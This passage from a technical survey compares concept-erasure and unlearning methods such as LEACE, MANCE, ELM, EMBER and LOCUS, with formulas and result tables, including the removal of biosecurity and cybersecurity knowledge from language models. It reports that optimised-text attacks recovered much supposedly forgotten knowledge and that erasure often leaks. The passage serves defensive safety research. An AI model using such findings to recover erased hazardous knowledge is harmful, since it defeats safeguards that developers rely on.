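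The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser, and it applies to the whole population, not to groups within it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might remain recoverable among nurses, for example, even if it was guarded across all professions. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable if the attribute is correlated with something the vectors must still predict.

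Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The vectors should reveal whether a patient has a collapsed lung but not whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would therefore average 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for those without. LEACE forces these averages to be equal. To separate the two diagnoses equally well in both groups, the score must then be 0.77 lower for patients with tubes than for others with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis could use that difference to detect the tube.

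He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each diagnosis and lets the overall averages differ. It recovered most of the accuracy lost under LEACE, with a similar amount of leakage within each diagnosis. The proof of this conflict needs fewer assumptions than the one for image models, because it covers only linear predictors.

### MANCE and the shape of natural data

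In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to remove nonlinear information as well. They assume that vectors from real inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. According to their "manifold constraint hypothesis", edits that stay on this surface do less damage to other concepts than equally effective edits in arbitrary directions.

MANCE first trains a small nonlinear network to predict the target concept. For each vector, it finds the direction $u$ in which that prediction changes fastest. It then looks at how the vector's nearest natural neighbours spread out, using their main directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ and the extent $\sigma_l$ of the spread along each one, and computes

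$$d=\sum_{l=1}^{r}\sigma_l\,(v_l^{\top}u)\,v_l$$

If the neighbours spread only along $(1,0)$ and $u$ is $(0.6,0.8)$, then $d$ points along $(1,0)$ and MANCE discards the rest of $u$. MANCE then shrinks the vector's component along $d$, moving the vector by at most a set fraction of its average distance to its neighbours. It repeats this process, training a new network every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second formula that removes the largest differences in how the groups vary.

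The paper reports 119 test settings. Of these, 39 come from testing thirteen language models on three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). The other 80 come from testing 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, each with two different sets of other attributes to preserve. The table covers the language models. Leakage is a new nonlinear classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, in percentage points. The budget is the most accuracy a method may lose on a related concept that should survive, such as profession when gender is the target.

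| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Erased to chance | Leakage, 5-point budget | Erased to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |

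The second number in each count is the number of settings in which the method stayed within the budget. MANCE++ erased almost everything at the five-point budget, but it exceeded the one-point budget in six of the 39 settings. For gender, which is strongly correlated with profession, MANCE++ reached chance in 12 of 13 models at the five-point budget. Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method, did so in none. Obliviator's other figures are uncertain because another table in the paper shows only 13 of its 39 settings within the one-point budget.

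The last row supports the hypothesis less firmly than Avitan and colleagues suggest. The version in that row ignores the manifold, but it also uses one step size for every vector, so either change could explain the difference. The leakage test uses the same general kind of network as the erasure, and a different kind might find more leakage. MANCE took about eight minutes to remove gender on a fast GPU, compared with seconds for LEACE.

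Two other papers connect erasing an attribute with changing it. *MUtE* (2026) pairs each erasure function with a mapping that changes the attribute's value in a vector, and reports that many concepts in language models appear as simple shifts in location. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses the same vectors for both tasks.

### Erasing knowledge from a language model

Someone who wants a chatbot to stop explaining how to make a biological weapon has a different problem, because the target is a field of knowledge that the model can write about. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted the idea behind ESD to this task. Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), uses the original model with two added descriptions of the writer, an expert ($c_-$) and a novice ($c_+$). The edited model should choose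 the next token $x_t$ with probability

$$P^{*}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ is the strength. Suppose the target is Harry Potter and the model must name Harry's best friend, with only two possible answers. It gives "Ron" a probability of 0.8 and "Tom" 0.2. As an expert it gives 0.9 and 0.1, and as a novice 0.1 and 0.9. With $\eta=1$, the products are $0.8\times0.1/0.9=0.09$ and $0.2\times0.9/0.1=1.8$, so the new probability of "Ron" is about 5%. The novice plays the role of the anchor concept.

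ELM trains low-rank adapters in the model's early layers to match these probabilities on texts about the target. A second loss term keeps predictions the same on other texts. For smaller models, a third term trains the model on passages generated from the new probabilities, so that it still writes fluently when asked about the target.

Gandikota and colleagues measure "innocence" by accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target, where guessing gives 25%, and by whether classifiers can find the answers in the model's activations. "Specificity" is performance on unrelated tests, such as MMLU, a broad exam. They measure fluency, which they call "seamlessness", by using a different language model to compute the perplexity of the edited model's answers about the target. Lower perplexity should mean more natural text. The table compares ELM with RMU, which trains a model so that its activations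 for dangerous texts match a random vector.

| Model | Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
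| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |

ELM lowered both models' accuracy on the target subject to near chance. The paper also reports more fluent text than with RMU, but perplexity supports this only for Zephyr, not for Llama. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency because repetitive text can score well. Without the second loss term, Zephyr's MMLU accuracy also fell to about chance, at 23.6%. Even the full method slightly lowered accuracy on harmless subjects close to the target.

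#### EMBER and LOCUS

Newer methods differ from ELM mainly in where in the model they act. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) argues that erasure often fails because it leaves out the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer. The paper's add-on procedure, EMBER, splits the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share. To erase Harry Potter, it would subtract the features common to tokens such as "Hogwarts" and "wand".

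In tests on 18 topics, the benefit was largest when Suslik and colleagues trained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the target. With EMBER and a related edit to deeper layers, Llama 3.1 8B then answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. Adding EMBER to RMU or to another method, CRISP, had mixed results in Gemma 2 2B. The model answered more open-ended questions about the target correctly, which is worse for erasure, but it retained much more knowledge of similar topics.

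In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) search for the components to edit instead of choosing them in advance. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each dangerous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps activations between the two, one component at a time, to see which components affect the answer. In those components, it removes the directions that distinguish the dangerous questions, except where they overlap with directions used for other tasks. It then trains the same components further, leaving out changes that would affect those tasks.

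On Qwen3 8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on dangerous questions from 62.1% to 38.9% and retained 95.8% of general performance. Reversed training on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% but retained only 87.4% of general performance. LOCUS's advantage over reversed training was therefore mainly in preserving general performance. The main comparison leaves out ELM, which came much closer to 25% on other models.

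### Removal and suppression as intentions

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which organises research on unlearning in language models, sorts methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge from the weights or only to suppress it in the answers. The removal methods include gradient ascent (reversed training) and task arithmetic, which subtracts a task vector from the weights. The paper divides most suppression methods by whether they act on the input, the internal representations or the output.

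They then argue that gradient ascent, despite its purpose, performs suppression, because its loss rewards errors only when the forgotten text appears. In one experiment they describe, models failed an ordinary question when it appeared next to one about forgotten material, which suggests that they still detected the material and answered badly in response. In another, an attack with optimised text recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In tests on image models, however, gradient ascent and task vectors were among the hardest erasures to reverse.

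A method's intention also doesn't reliably show what remains inside the model. RMU counts as a suppression method, but the classifiers in the ELM study detected almost no trace of the target knowledge in any layer after RMU. ELM would probably count as a suppression method too, because it specifies new answers instead of reversing the loss. Ren and colleagues also write that LoRA can't truly erase knowledge because the original weights stay frozen, but that reason no longer applies once a developer merges the adapter into those weights.

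### Strategy, level and scope

| Method | Optimisation strategy | Intervention level | Semantic scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Trained classifiers and projections | Word vectors or activations | An attribute |
| LEACE | Closed-form | Activations in one layer or every layer | An attribute |
| MANCE | Small steps guided by retrained classifiers | Activations in one layer | An attribute |
| ELM | Loss-based, with an add-on module | Weights in early layers | A field of knowledge or a fictional world |
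| EMBER | Factorisation, then subtraction | Token embeddings | A topic |
| LOCUS | Closed-form, then loss-based | Weights in selected components | A field of knowledge |

The optimisation strategies apply directly to language models and internal representations. LEACE solves an equation once, as closed-form edits of image models do, and ELM trains on a loss closely related to ESD's. INLP and MANCE resemble adversarial training because each round searches for information that earlier rounds missed. However, a specific method may not transfer even when its strategy does. *Obliviate* (2026) warns that methods for language models don't transfer easily to image generators that also predict one token at a time.

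The intervention level needs a new definition for language models, because most have no separate text encoder, cross-attention layers or denoiser. A useful description would name the layer, the component within it and whether the method changes weights or activations. Some edits to activations can also be made by changing weights. For example, LEACE multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, so a developer can build it into the weights of a linear layer that follows. MANCE can't be built in this way, because its edit depends on each vector's neighbours.

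A method that acts on one layer may also have to account for the others. To remove information about parts of speech from entire language models, Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE to one layer at a time, from first to last, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. It is less clear whether erasing knowledge requires finding where the model stores it. Das and Roy found that the top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of the measured effect in Qwen3 8B. But Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked as well as changing the ones that seemed to hold the knowledge.

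Semantic scope changes meaning the most in this setting. Everyone in a set of biographies has a gender, so erasing gender means hiding each person's value without having to remove any picture or passage. For a single fact, such as who wrote a certain book, a developer may be able to list the relevant training texts, which makes the task similar to data unlearning. The relevant neighbours can also differ. Ren and colleagues describe work in which models kept more of their general ability when the texts to preserve had the same sentence structure as those to forget, such as "Who is the author of" followed by another title.

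It is harder to define the limits of a field of knowledge, because the same concept can be useful or dangerous. *ConceptGuard* (2026) tests whether unlearning methods can separate harmful from harmless uses, with 2,583 pairs of such uses covering 68 concepts. Four methods, tested on four models, did this poorly, and the results depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.
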